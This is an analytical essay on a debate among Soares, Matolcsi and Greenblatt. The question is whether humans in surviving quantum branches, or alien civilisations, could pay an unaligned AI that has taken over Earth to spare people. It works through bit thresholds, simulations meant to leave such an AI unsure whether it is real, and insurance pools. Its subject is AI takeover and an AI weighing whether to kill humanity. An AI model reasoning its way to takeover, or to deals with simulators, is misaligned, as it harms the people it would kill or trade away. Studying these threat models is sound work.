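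An even-odds quantum coincidence, such as a radioactive atom decaying within its half-life, happens in half of the branches by measure. If humanity needs two such events to survive, it survives in a quarter of the branches, and if it needs 75, it survives in 2⁻⁷⁵ of them. People in this debate count each halving of probability or measure as one bit, so 10 bits is about one in a thousand and 30 bits is about one in a billion.

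### Where the number comes from

2⁷⁵ is about 4 × 10²², so winners with 2⁻⁷⁵ of the measure can buy at most about one part in 4 × 10²² of what the AI could obtain, even if they offer everything they have and are certain to deliver it. Soares treats that fraction as one star, which is right if there are roughly 4 × 10²² stars within reach.

Ord's figures suggest somewhat fewer than 75 coincidences. With 20 billion galaxies and about 100 billion stars in each, there are 2 × 10²¹ stars, and the threshold for buying one star is 71 bits. The difference hardly matters in a back-of-the-envelope argument, because a 20-fold error in the number of stars moves the threshold by only about four bits.

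Soares chose 75 coincidences as a landmark for the point at which the winners can't buy a star with their whole universe. He did not base the number on any attempt to work out how many branches survive. Matolcsi at first took it for an estimate of humanity's odds, and wrote in his post that he didn't believe the chance of success was that low. In the comments he asked whether 2⁻⁷⁵ was the chance of getting an aligned AI at the moment someone presses the button, and Soares clarified that it marked only the point at which the winners could no longer buy a star.

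Soares asks how many quantum outcomes someone would have to choose to turn a losing civilisation into a winning one. If 75 would be enough, those outcomes also occur by chance in at least 2⁻⁷⁵ of the branches. Countless quantum events affect history, and many different combinations of them might save a civilisation. The winning share is the total measure of all the combinations that work, so a share of 2⁻⁷⁵ doesn't mean that the outcome depends on 75 particular atoms.

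### The threshold for keeping people alive

A month's delay loses an AI about 25 billion stars, so winners who can only just afford one star can't come close to paying for people to stay alive on Earth while the AI expands. The table shows our figures for how many bits away from victory humanity can be before the trade fails. A lower number of bits means that the winners need a larger share. All figures assume that payment is certain, and the last column uses Matolcsi's budget of one part in ten million.

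| What the AI gives up | Cost fraction (c) | Most bits if the winners spend everything | Most bits if they spend one part in ten million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One star, handed over later | 5 × 10⁻²² | 71 (Soares: 75) | 48 (Soares: 52) |
| Two days, to scan people's minds | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 40 | 17 |
| One month | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 36 | 13 |
| One year, no alien rivals | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 32 | 9 |
| One year, Matolcsi's upper estimate | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 27 | 3 |

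The 39-bit difference between 75 bits and 36 is a factor of more than 500 billion. For AIs that are impatient or in a race, the threshold for a month's delay is far lower still. It is about 7 bits at a 10% discount rate, even if the payment isn't late, and under 3 bits for two racing AIs whose industries double every month.

A star handed over later also helps nobody if the AI has killed everyone and kept no record of them. The AI would at least have to scan people's minds, and the two-day delay would lose it about two billion times as much as giving up the star. So unless the AI would have made the scans for its own reasons, the limit for any kind of rescue is about 40 bits. Soares meant his example to show how poor the survivors might be, but choosing a star made the trade look much easier to make than it is.

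### Why a 20% chance of success is not a 20% share

Soares's remark about the 20% means that a forecast doesn't give the winning share. The forecaster may be unsure about only one fact of computer science, which is whether a civilisation like ours can bumble its way into aligning AI. If it can, there are hardly any victims to rescue, and if it can't, hardly anyone is left to pay for a rescue. An AI that has taken over is probably in the second case, and may be able to confirm this by studying how its makers failed. Soares draws a comparison with physics, where we should probably put the chance that something can travel faster than light at more than one in a billion, but we don't conclude that one photon in every billion does so. He guesses that the outcome is already "grossly overdetermined". An AI could treat the 20% as the winning share only if it still gave weight to possibilities it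 had found to be false.

### When the branches parted

The winning share also depends on how far back one starts counting. Branches that split last week contain the same people, but after a century they have almost nobody in common. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Soares describes a trade-off between the number of survivors and how much they have to do with us.

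The extreme case is people who have already seen the skies darken and heard the AI's self-replicating factories coming. Any branch that splits from theirs at that point contains the same people, and any survivors would have every reason to pay for the versions of themselves who didn't survive. But almost none of them survive, because hardly any run of luck could save them so late. Soares thinks the share who do is far below 2⁻⁷⁵. He considers this obvious and says he only wanted a fixed point from which to work backwards.

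Luck has more room to change the outcome if the surviving worlds split from ours earlier. Soares guesses that the points of no return come weeks, months or perhaps years before the end, but he doesn't think they come decades before, because over decades quantum chance changes who is born. He imagines replacing Hitler in the 1880s with a charismatic statesman who loved science and influenced the following culture in just the right way, though he has no idea how many bits that would take or how many such routes there are. Survivors in a world that split from ours that early would be more like our distant cousins. Soares expects them to care most about populations close to their own, such as versions of themselves that nearly died, and to have an enormous number of lost worlds to pay for. They would also have trouble telling which lost worlds had really existed.

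Matolcsi replies that only the ratio of lost worlds to surviving ones matters, since the survivors also have an enormous number of branches. This is right, and the clearing condition already accounts for it. Moving the starting point back therefore helps the losers whenever the winning share grows by more than the winners' generosity shrinks.

Matolcsi mentions a case in which the share is 2⁻⁷⁵ counted from now but was still one in a million 40 years ago. He asks, half seriously, whether he should then make his plea to people over 40. Starting the count 40 years earlier multiplies the share by almost 4 × 10¹⁶. Greenblatt guesses that people whose branches split from ours 35 years ago would care at least a tenth as much about us as people whose branches had not split from ours, because many of them are over 50 and exist in both sets of branches. If they spent only a tenth as much, the AI would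 still be offered about 4 × 10¹⁵ times more than if the count started now. With a share of one in a million, the winners could cover a month's delay with one part in 59,000 of their resources.

Closer populations are also unlikely to use up the budget. By our calculation, a competent civilisation that loses control in 1% of its own branches could secure a month's delay in all of those branches with about 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ of its resources, less than two millionths of Matolcsi's budget. The rest would be available for worlds like ours, if the civilisation wanted to help them.

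How far back one may go depends partly on who counts as the same person. Soares thinks people define this very narrowly. He once watched a friend toss a quantum coin for a treat, lose, and mourn that a different person would get to eat it. Matolcsi uses a much broader definition. Two years from now, most branches will contain someone with his memories and his ID card, and he expects that person to want to save the others. Greenblatt points out that anyone who cares about their genetic copies can go back to their own birth. Someone who cares about sharing the same life experiences might go back only to the age of 16, but for most people that is still a decade or more ago.

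In his post, Matolcsi goes further and asks why the count shouldn't start 200 years ago. The other civilisation only has to be similar enough to ours that his writing the proposal is evidence that someone there would think of it too. He believes this condition is easy to meet, since the idea comes naturally to people who aren't sure their own alignment plans will work.

Matolcsi also thinks that if we decide to pay, our luckier counterparts probably decide the same, so our decision helps save us. Soares compares this to a child who watches a firefighter pull a woman from a burning building and says they would do it too if they were big and strong. Matolcsi accepts the comparison for rescuers from dath ilan, a fictional and much better-run version of Earth, but not for rescuers who are genetic copies of people alive today. A paperclip-maximizing AI has no reason to care who deserves the credit.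 But the dispute matters to people now because it affects whether their promises are evidence of what their luckier counterparts will do.

Soares's dath ilan example again shows that buying survival takes far more than a star. Suppose that one branch in a billion looks like dath ilan and nearly always survives, while the others look like Earth and nearly always die. Soares says that if the survivors spend a millionth of their resources on the dead, each lost world gets one part in a quintillion of a universe, which is enough to keep it going. Multiplying the two fractions gives a quadrillionth, a thousand times more than he says. That would buy about two million stars, but it would cover only a thousandth of what the AI loses by stopping to scan everyone. To buy a month's delay, dath ilan would have to spend 1.7% of its resources.

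### What one person's work implies

Matolcsi and Greenblatt thought Soares's career was evidence against a share as low as 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares works on AI safety and presumably believes the work helps. But if quantum fluctuations had been slightly different around his conception, his parents would have had a different child. Matolcsi argues that if all the quantum chance of the past 50 years makes a difference of at most 2⁻⁷⁵ to the outcome, then Soares's life's work can't make a bigger difference. In that case, he should buy malaria bednets instead, because he could calculate how many years of life he was saving.

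Greenblatt supposes that Soares is 35 and that the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by 1 in 10 billion if he had never existed. If Soares believed the difference was far smaller, one might expect him to do something else. His existence depended on a bit of quantum randomness 35 years ago, and a bit of randomness could also produce other people who were just as useful, so one bit can lower the risk by at least 1 in 10 billion. Greenblatt infers that 75 bits could lower it by more, and that the surviving share must be vastly greater than 2⁻⁷⁵.

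The argument can be made exact. Let p₁ be the fraction of branches that survive among those where such a person is born, and p₀ the fraction among those where nobody like that is. If chance decides between the two with even odds, the winning share is

w = ½ p₁ + ½ p₀

The value of the person's work is the difference, p₁ − p₀, which we call δ. Since p₀ can't be less than zero, p₁ is at least δ, and so

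w ≥ δ / 2

If δ is 1 in 10 billion, the winning share is at least 1 in 20 billion, or about 2⁻³⁴. That is nearly two trillion times as large as 2⁻⁷⁵.

A person as useful as Soares may take more than one bit of luck. If such a person appears with probability h instead of one half, the lower bound becomes h × δ. If only one child in a million would be useful enough, the bound falls to 10⁻¹⁶, or 53 bits. That is still a much larger share than the winners would need to buy a star, but it is too small to buy even scanned minds. The argument against 75 bits therefore holds up well, but whether the winners could buy anyone's survival depends on numbers that Greenblatt made up for the example.

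Soares answered that his claim was much more plausible over years than over decades, because 50 years is long enough to "reroll the population dice". Greenblatt and Matolcsi each replied with a version of the argument for a shorter period.

Greenblatt goes back only ten years and uses ten bits of luck to change the weather, or which children are born, so that Soares avoids an illness and gets one more week of work. If 20 years of his work lower the risk by 1 in 10 billion, a week lowers it by about 1 in 10 trillion. That luck occurs in about one branch in a thousand, so by our method the surviving share is at least 10⁻¹⁶. This is about 2⁻⁵³, the same 53 bits as before, and more than three million times as large as 2⁻⁷⁵.

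Matolcsi thinks that an important researcher has at least a 0.1% chance each year of dying, falling seriously ill or losing their career to a scandal, and that smaller setbacks are common. Over the next year, a branch that is luckier than 90% of the others should therefore contain about a hundredth of a year more of Soares's work than a typical one. If only 2⁻⁷⁵ of all branches survive, the survival rate among the luckiest tenth can be at most ten times as high, or about 2⁻⁷². So an extra hundredth of a year of Soares's work lowers the risk by at most 2⁻⁷². Matolcsi concludes that a full year lowers it by at most 2⁻⁶². We get 2⁻⁶⁵, which is slightly worse for Soares's position.

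Matolcsi concedes that even 2⁻⁶² could make the work worthwhile, because so much is at stake, but says that malaria would be the better cause if Soares's made-up number had been 100 instead of 75. This depends on what Soares values. At 2⁻⁶², we calculate that a year of work saves less than two billionths of a life if one counts only the eight billion people on Earth, but is worth about 400 stars to someone who values resources linearly. With 100 in place of 75, it would still be worth about a hundred-thousandth of a star, and that fraction of a star's light is some 20,000 times as much as reaches Earth. Soares seems to be closer to the second view, since he thinks one large universe is more than twice as good as two small ones. The comparison with malaria is therefore a weaker argument against him than Matolcsi supposes. It is more convincing if Soares believes that his work makes more than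 a one-in-10-billion difference, as most people in his position surely do.

### What Soares granted

Soares first responded that his choice of work doesn't depend on how firmly physics has settled the outcome. He argued that someone in a fully deterministic universe who didn't know whether it would live or die would still have reason to try to save it. Another participant suggested that a person might work on alignment for the same reasons people vote, because many people can make a difference together even if one can't. The lower bound assumes that a single person's work matters, so it doesn't apply to someone who reasons this way.

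Soares gave his main answer when Matolcsi asked him to admit that the share, starting from now, is probably not vastly below 2⁻⁷⁵. He agreed that this was true in some of the worlds he finds plausible, and he acts with those worlds in mind because they are the ones in which his choices matter. But he had been talking about the worlds in which Earth is doomed.

Greenblatt had noticed the same gap and called the argument a bit messy. The figure of 1 in 10 billion is an average over possible underlying facts, some of which would make Soares's work very useful and others useless. The winning share depends instead on how the quantum branches divide once those facts are fixed.

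Suppose Soares gives a 1% chance to a world where the outcome is still undecided and his career lowers the risk by 1 in 100 million. In the other 99%, the outcome is settled and his career changes nothing. The average reduction is 1 in 10 billion, as Greenblatt assumes. In the first world, the winning share is at least 1 in 200 million, and the winners could cover a month's delay with at most 0.34% of what they own. In the others, the lower bound on the winning share is zero. Soares can therefore believe that his work is useful and also that, if humanity loses, it probably loses in nearly every branch. But he can't treat a tiny winning share as certain, because then his work would be useless too.

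Soares also gave his guesses for different starting points, assuming that Earth is doomed from each. Starting from fifty years ago, he thinks fewer than 75 bits would very likely have been enough, because 75 bits allows for a great many changes to who is born. Starting from 2024, his best guess is that saving us would take more than 75 bits, though he hadn't thought about it in detail and was open to argument. He considers people as good as dead once they can hear the factories. He said in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that none of this was a crux for him.

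The guess for 2024 seems too pessimistic to us. As a very rough rule, Soares suggests that rescuing a population that is nowhere near solving alignment takes about as many bits as specifying a friendly AI would, given what those people already know. That might be right if the missing design had to appear by luck, but lucky events could also stop anyone from building the dangerous AI or give people more time. Matolcsi imagines that someone drops a nuclear bomb on Taiwan, which halts chip development, while the president of El Salvador hears a good pitch for designer babies and legalises the experiments. He finds it hard to believe that the total probability of all such routes is less than 2⁻⁷⁵ over five years. Soares replied that it wouldn't shock him if we were more than "a few epileptic seizures and a well-placed thunderstorm away from the other outcome". Neither of them tried to estimate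 how likely any of these routes was.

### What one branch in 10 billion can buy

Even if Greenblatt's argument fully succeeds, the winners would have little to trade with. Greenblatt admitted that survival in only about one branch in 10 billion is "rough from a trade perspective". Matolcsi admitted the same about one in a billion, if the AI has to accept a year's delay to keep people physically alive. The table gives our figures for the fraction of their resources the winners would have to spend. The last row uses the lower bound from Greenblatt's ten-year version.

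| Winning share | Scanned minds | One month's delay | One year's delay, no alien rivals | One year's delay, Matolcsi's upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.0017% | 0.02% | 1% |
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 1.7% | 20% | 10 universes |
| One in 10 billion | 1% | 17% | 2 universes | 100 universes |
| One in 10 quadrillion | 10,000 universes | 170,000 universes | 2 million universes | 100 million universes |

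At one in 10 billion, the winners could still pay a patient AI to wait a month, but it would take a sixth of everything they own, more than a million times Matolcsi's budget of one part in ten million. People who mainly want to save their friends might agree to that. Total utilitarians would refuse, and Matolcsi's plan of letting a few willing people pay from their own shares would no longer work, because one person in six would have to give up everything.

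## Whether many possible AIs multiply the price

The clearing condition assumes that every AI in the losing branches wants the same thing. Soares pointed out in 2022 that this is unrealistic. If humans survive in 1% of branches, AIs with different goals divide the other 99%. One makes paperclips in 1% of branches, another makes giant gold obelisks in 1%, and so on. The survivors have many AIs to pay, and they may struggle to work out what any of them wanted.

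### A hundred bits of possible AIs

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, quetzal_rainbow put numbers on this worry. If it takes 100 bits to describe which misaligned AI arises on Earth, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible AIs, which quetzal_rainbow converts to about 10³³. If the winners test each one in a simulation and give it ten planets for sparing people, as Matolcsi proposes, they need 10³⁴ planets. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ protons and Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, so there isn't enough matter for that many planets.

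The conversion is wrong, because 2¹⁰⁰ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. The price is therefore about 1.3 × 10³¹ planets, still 13 times as many Earths as quetzal_rainbow's two figures allow. Even if each of the roughly 2 × 10²¹ stars within reach had ten planets, the winners would own less than a 600-millionth of the planets they needed.

Quetzal_rainbow adds that winners who spent the entire universe could run 10²⁹ simulations. Any particular AI would then estimate a 0.0001 chance of being in one, and would prefer the planet it is on to an expected 0.001 of a planet. The correction matters more here. If each possible AI also takes over one real world, we calculate that its chance of being in a simulation is about 7%. By sparing people, it expects to gain 0.73 planets and lose 0.93, so it should still refuse, though the margin is small.

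With either conversion, the objection assumes that one civilisation has to pay every AI that might exist.

### Paying one AI drawn at random

Matolcsi replied that each winning branch needs to pay only one AI. The winners "spin a big quantum wheel" and trade with whichever AI comes up. An AI that arises in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the losing branches comes up in 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the winning ones, so it receives a tiny share of the payments for bearing a tiny share of the cost.

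To put this in the clearing condition, let u be one kind of AI's share of the losing branches, and g the share of the winners' payments that goes to it. That kind of AI gains from sparing people if

w × f × q × g > (1 − w) × c × u

If the winners draw each kind of AI as often as it arises, g equals u, so the two cancel and leave the original condition.

A small example shows the same thing. Suppose humans win ten of 100 branches of equal measure. Four kinds of AI control the other 90, and each must give up one planet per branch to spare people. In each branch that humans win, they draw one of the four kinds at random and use ten planets for what it wants.

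| What the AI wants | Branches it controls | Planets it gives up | Winning branches that draw it | Planets it receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclips | 36 | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Gold obelisks | 27 | 27 | 3 | 30 |
| Staples | 18 | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Corkscrews | 9 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Every kind of AI receives ten planets for every nine it gives up, the same rate a single kind would get if it controlled all 90 branches. Splitting the four kinds into 2¹⁰⁰ would not change the ratio. Likewise, in Soares's example, winners with 1% of the measure must give 99 units for each unit the AIs give up, whether the other 99 branches contain one kind of AI or 99.

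The draw has to come out differently in different branches. If all the winners ran the same calculation to choose an AI, they might all choose the same one and leave the rest with no reason to spare anybody. Using a quantum coin to choose avoids this. One participant suggested that the winners could instead compute an average over the possible AIs, if that can be done. An AI with linear returns would value a whole payment in a few branches as much as a small fraction of one in all of them.

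Another commenter, avturchin, illustrates the cancellation with the example of trying to resurrect a dead person by generating a random file. The file almost certainly describes someone else. But if people in enough other branches do the same, one of them will probably produce the right person, while this branch produces someone whom people in another branch were trying to resurrect.

Matolcsi thought that this reply required a real multiverse. Greenblatt thinks it should also work without one, provided the AI follows something like updateless decision theory and starts from reasonable probabilities. If only one history is real, an AI that takes its own existence as given weighs a guaranteed loss against a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance that the winners would have drawn it. It should accept the trade only if it also accounts for how unlikely it was to arise.

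The cancellation also depends on how well the winners know the odds. Suppose that in the small case they know the four kinds of AI but not how common each is, so they draw all four equally often. Each kind receives 25 planets on average, which is enough for the staple and corkscrew AIs. The other two do better by killing everyone, so the winners save 27 Earths instead of 90. To win over the paperclip AI as well, they would have to raise the payment from ten planets per branch to more than 14.4. In general, the price for each kind of AI rises by the factor u/g.

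### When the winners' guesses are too spread out

Soares considers a draw of this kind in his dath ilan example, where one branch in a billion survives. Dath ilan's people could toss 30 quantum coins to choose which of the billion dead civilisations to help. He objects that they could draw only from the civilisations that might plausibly have existed, and he thinks these vastly outnumber the ones that really died.

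He pictures the real branches as thin, wiggly curves on a disk. It's easy to pick a random point on the disk and draw a plausible curve through it, but very hard to pick only points on the real curves.

His other comparison is with a gas that is squeezed into a corner of a box, then released, so that its molecules bounce around for 13 billion years. Anyone who then measures the pressure and temperature can write down an arrangement of molecules that matches the measurements. But if they ran the motion backwards from that arrangement, the molecules would almost certainly not gather in the corner. The laws of motion turn each starting arrangement into exactly one later arrangement, so the number that could have come from the corner doesn't grow as the gas spreads, and the number that match the measurements is enormously larger.

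Suppose a very small gas of 50 molecules starts in one half of a box and spreads through all of it. Each molecule now has twice as much room, which adds one bit of uncertainty, or 50 bits in total. So only about one in 10¹⁵ plausible guesses at the present arrangement could have come from the starting half.

Soares says that starting the simulation slightly earlier doesn't help, because the gas had already spread out ten minutes ago. The winners would have to start close to the Big Bang. Only people who already have the AI's code know exactly which AI to pay, and he thinks nearly all of them die. Survivors whose history split from ours earlier are more numerous, but they have to guess which AI to pay. Having to guess is a drawback of counting from an earlier starting point, as Matolcsi wanted to do when he argued against the 75-bit threshold.

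If the winners' guesses contain N more bits of uncertainty than reality does, only 2⁻ᴺ of what they pay goes to AIs that exist. The clearing condition becomes

w × f × q × 2⁻ᴺ > (1 − w) × c

Soares suspects that even after spending stars on the problem, the winners would have more than 50 bits left over. He says that if one branch in a billion survives, they then can't buy a star. His arithmetic is right, since one in a billion is 30 bits and 50 more makes 80, which exceeds both his threshold of 75 and the 71 we get from Ord's figures. By our calculation, winners who gave away everything could offer each AI about a five-hundredth of a star, which would compensate a patient AI for a delay of roughly a seventh of a microsecond.

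In the dath ilan example, each lost world gets 10⁻¹⁵ of a universe once Soares's arithmetic is corrected. With 50 leftover bits, that falls to about 9 × 10⁻³¹ of a universe, or about two billionths of a star.

Soares considers 50 bits very generous and thinks even mature superintelligences could easily be left with 1,000, in which case the winners could offer practically nothing. The table below gives our figures for the largest number of leftover bits at which the trade still works if sparing people delays a patient AI by a month. The figures assume that payment is certain and are rounded to the nearest bit.

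| Winning share | If the winners spend one part in ten million | If the winners spend everything |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13 | 36 |
| 10% | 9 | 33 |
| 1% | 6 | 29 |
| One in a million | Too poor even with perfect guesses | 16 |
| One in a billion | Too poor even with perfect guesses | 6 |

Of the objections to the price a patient AI would charge, only Soares's would, if right, defeat the trade even for winners with half of the measure.

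We think the argument overstates N in one respect. The winners need to know what an AI wants, which may take far fewer bits than describing the AI. If a thousand different AIs all want paperclips, winners who mistake one for another will still correctly make paperclips. But they must also predict which of those AIs would spare people, and Soares would probably say that this brings back much of the uncertainty.

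### Whether the AI can tell that it is real

Matolcsi replied that if the winners' superintelligent helpers can't tell which civilisations really existed, he sees no reason why an AI that has only just taken over a planet could tell whether its own civilisation did.

Matolcsi imagines a universe with just two AIs. One wants paperclips and the other corkscrews, and their worlds have little in common. One is in a simulation run by aliens, but neither can tell which one it is. If the simulated AI gives up a planet, it gets ten real ones. If the other AI does, it loses the planet and gets nothing. Matolcsi expects both to give up a planet, even though the aliens never guessed that the real AI existed.

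The same reasoning applies to the 100 branches above. Suppose each of the ten winners simulates one AI, but none of the simulated AIs resembles any of the 90 real ones. An AI that can't tell whether it is simulated or real still has a 10% chance of gaining ten planets and a 90% chance of losing one. It expects to gain 1 planet and lose 0.9, as it would if the winners had guessed perfectly.

This gives the simulations a use that they didn't have when the winners knew which AIs to pay. Without the simulations, an AI in control of a planet could conclude that AIs of its kind really arise. It would then know that it bore the full cost and got only 2⁻ᴺ of the payment. If the winners also simulate AIs that never arise, an AI can't conclude from being in control that its kind really arises.

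Soares thought the AI should still be almost certain that it was real. The winners could run any of about 2ᴺ plausible simulations, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if they had run the one that matched the AI's world. Matolcsi answered that, from the AI's point of view, it would be just as remarkable if real history had produced that world. Both possibilities become less likely by the same factor, so the odds between them don't change.

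The commenter dxu disagreed, appealing to a Solomonoff inductor, an idealised reasoner that considers every program that could have generated what it sees and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program for a simulated history has to find the simulation inside a branch as well as pick out the branch, so it is longer than a program for a real history and gets less weight. Matolcsi replied that specifying a planet with a server on it takes no more bits than specifying Earth. Soares said this would be right if the winners had only one simulation to run, but they have about 2ᴺ to choose from, so the AI needs another N bits to specify which one it is in.

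### How the argument ended

By then, neither was persuading the other. Matolcsi offered to bet $100 on the verdict of judges they both trusted, and Soares accepted. While they worked out the terms in private, Matolcsi persuaded Soares that the objection failed. Soares then wrote in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* that his own argument about the winners' poor guesses "was straightforwardly incorrect".

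One reason was that the winners wouldn't have to guess. They could look for planets in their own region where life has evolved, wait until the inhabitants are about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that AI as their sample. In the gas analogy, this is like looking into a second box filled the same way instead of inventing an arrangement of molecules. The civilisations they find are products of real history, so each kind of AI turns up in the sample about as often as it really arises.

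Soares thought it was enough that, in some worlds, such aliens could be nearby and the winners could hide from them using few resources, though he noted that neither is certain. The shortage of aliens may not matter much for the price. If only one winner in ten finds a suitable planet, that winner has to pay ten times as much to make up for the others. At a 10% winning share, we calculate that a month's delay would then require about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ of its resources, well within Matolcsi's budget of one part in ten million.

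Soares also accepted that the trade can work when the winners' guesses are poor. If the simulations are convincing, and the AIs can't predict any difference between the values of real and simulated AIs, then AIs as a whole gain resources by accepting the trade. Each AI can therefore expect to gain, as long as it can't find out whether it is real or simulated.

He still maintained that the scheme amounts to selling people to local aliens. In his version, the winners hide, wait for the AI to give its makers one star, and then pay it two. They could get the same result without hiding if they paid the AI one star for its makers and gave the makers another. An AI that expected such customers would have a reason to keep copies of the people it killed.

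Soares thinks this view gives a better idea of who the buyers would be. Some aliens might rescue humans because they had hoped for the same treatment. Others might want humans for their own purposes, so he expects the result to be weird rather than nice. He notes that people who say they would rescue doomed aliens rarely add that they would do it only for aliens who would have rescued them. He takes this as a sign that such purchases would depend more on the buyer's values than on any agreement. But he conceded that the share of buyers honouring an agreement is "not vanishingly small", although his earlier arguments had implied that it was.

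Matolcsi would still run some invented simulations as well as buying the freedom of real aliens. An AI might eventually discover that no friendly aliens are within its reach, but it would still have a reason to keep people alive if it knew that civilisations also ran invented simulations.

Dxu later said that the argument still looked wrong, because if the winners' guesses are so spread out, most of the worlds they consider are never simulated. Dxu imagined a Solomonoff inductor that works out the whole quantum multiverse and finds that its own world lies on a real branch of high measure and that no winner simulated that world. It would correctly conclude that it was real, and the winners' offer would be worth nothing to it. Dxu admitted that the reasoner would have to tell a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind can do, but thought the idealised case was still the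 right guide.

Soares partly agrees. He thinks it would be hard to fool a superintelligence about whether it is real, and that if the winners can't fool it, their purchasing power "drops dramatically". But he considers the point moot because the winners could still make the offer to real AIs on nearby alien planets.

The objection is weaker against Matolcsi's scheme than against a trade with a mature AI, because the scheme requires the AI to bind itself while it is still far from a Solomonoff inductor and not yet clever enough to investigate whether it is real. But an AI that expects to find out later that it is real has a reason to wait, so the winners have to offer it a reward for binding itself early that outweighs the chance to find out.

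## Pooling the risk with other civilisations

If humans lose control of their AI in nearly every branch, too few branches remain where humans can pay for the rest. Other species may have done better. In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt suggests that civilisations which don't yet know whether they will control their AI could insure one another. Those that kept control would pay the AIs that had taken over elsewhere to spare their makers.

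The clearing condition still applies, but w is now the winning share of the whole pool instead of humanity's own share. Pooling creates no new resources, so it helps humans only if other members win in cases where humans lose.

### What evolved life could afford

Greenblatt began with a simpler estimate that needs no agreement between species. In his cautious case, evolved life as a whole holds 1% of the measure and uses a millionth of its resources for rescue, so each losing AI can expect about one part in 100 million of a universe. That easily compensates a patient AI with no rivals for a year's delay, but makes up only a third of the loss if alien rivals surround it.

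Soares was willing to assume the 1%, though he doubted that humans hold nearly that much, even counting every branch of the past 12,000 years. He objected to the millionth, because he expected successful species to spend their resources on populations closer to their own. By our calculation, they could spend 99.8% of those resources on such populations and still cover a month's delay for everyone else with the remaining 0.2%, but they would need some reason to do so.

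Another commenter, TsviBT, worries that other species might have too much to offer. He imagines that, counting from the Triassic, relatives of crocodiles might end up controlling 20% of worlds, and humans who aligned their AI only 0.01%. The crocodile relatives would then have 2,000 times as much to trade with, and an AI would give more weight to what they wanted. Those resources would save humans only if the crocodile relatives cared whether humans lived.

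Greenblatt conceded that the case for rescuing one's own species, or similar ones, was clearer than the case for rescuing strangers, and that he had conflated the two. The insurance pool was his second attempt to explain why a civilisation might give up resources to rescue strangers.

### Three planets

In Greenblatt's example, three inhabited planets of equal measure are in the same universe. Each has a 50% risk of an AI takeover, independent of the others, and everyone knows this. The inhabitants would give at most a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. They agree that those who keep control of their planet will pay the AIs on the others to spare the people there. Inhabitants who would have broken the agreement if they had kept control get no help.

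Without the agreement, each planet's people have a 50% chance of dying. With it, they die only if all three planets lose control, and the chance of that is

½ × ½ × ½ = 12.5%

Even if only one planet wins, it can split its thousandth between the two AIs, giving each about 30 million times what a patient AI loses from a month's delay. The three civilisations will also be able to meet and trade in the far future, so the AIs have less reason to doubt that they will receive their share.

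The price is fair to each planet because it is as likely to be rescued as to pay. It pays if it wins and at least one other planet loses, and it is rescued if it loses and at least one other wins. Each of these outcomes has a 37.5% chance. So joining is worthwhile as long as the planet's people value their survival more than the payment.

Expanding the pool to ten planets lowers the chance that nobody is left to pay to about 0.1%. If each planet's risk is 85%, which is roughly how Greenblatt understands Soares's view, pooling three planets reduces the chance of death only to 61%, but pooling ten reduces it to 20% and pooling fifty to 0.03%.

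### When everyone fails together

All of these figures depend on the planets' risks being independent. Suppose instead that one fact about computer science decides the outcome for everyone. Then there is a 50% chance that all three planets win and nobody needs rescuing, and a 50% chance that all three lose and nobody can pay. Each planet's people are as likely to die as they would be without insurance.

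Insurance on Earth has the same limitation. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* states the general rule that parties can find a deal they all prefer if they are averse to risk and their risks are imperfectly correlated. A civilisation of total utilitarians has linear returns, so it is not averse to risk.

The second condition is harder to judge. Some correlation seems certain. In *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, one contributor points out that agents who reason alike tend to share the same biases, and that the difficulty of aligning AI is correlated between them too. (ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent has reason to help others because its own choice is evidence that similar agents elsewhere will make the same choice.)

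The table gives our figures for how partial correlation affects the chance that a given planet's people die, if each planet's own risk is 50%. We assume there is some chance that a shared fact settles the outcome for every planet at once, and that otherwise the risks are independent.

| Chance that one fact settles every outcome | Three planets | Ten planets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 31% | 25% |
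| 90% | 46% | 45% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Adding planets hardly helps once the correlation is strong, but this model assumes that a shared fact dooms either everybody or nobody. If even a few members survive in the bad worlds, a large pool might still have enough to offer, because keeping people alive takes so few of a patient AI's resources.

### The smoker with a tumour

Soares granted that the three planets should make the deal if they had no other options, but he thought trouble would start when the competent ones thought a little further and worked out their odds. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a large throat tumour who wants to join an insurance pool against cancer. The smoking stands for humanity's incompetence, and the tumour for its approaching death by AI. Nobody would join a pool with him. He can argue that the others would have wanted one before they had felt their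 own throats, but they can answer that they don't smoke. He may still get donations, but in Soares's view that is charity, not insurance.

Insurers call this problem adverse selection. The members at the lowest risk leave first, so the pool becomes poorer and has more claims per remaining member.

Greenblatt replied that one would want to join the pool at age ten, before taking up smoking. He imagined a selfish society in which everyone has a one-in-ten chance of becoming rich enough to own a galaxy. If every child promises to give up a millionth of that wealth on becoming rich, the promises can fund very good health insurance for the rest. (With 100 billion stars in a galaxy, we calculate about 11,000 stars for each person who doesn't get rich.) Real societies do this only to a limited extent, as when people buy life insurance young. Greenblatt attributes the limit to irrationality, legal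 obstacles and adverse selection.

He also described a more extreme version of the problem. Each planet starts with a 50% risk, but by thinking for a while it can find out whether its true risk is 99.99999% or 0.0000001%. At the start, everyone would prefer to make the deal before doing that thinking.

Suppose half the members of a very large pool are almost certain to win, the other half each have a one in ten million chance, and winners contribute a thousandth of their resources. If everyone stays, about half the members win, and each losing AI can be offered about a thousandth of a universe. If the competent half thinks first and leaves, only one in ten million of the remaining members wins, and the offer falls to one part in 10 billion. A patient AI without rivals would still wait a month for that, because the offer is six times what it would lose by waiting, but it would not wait a year.

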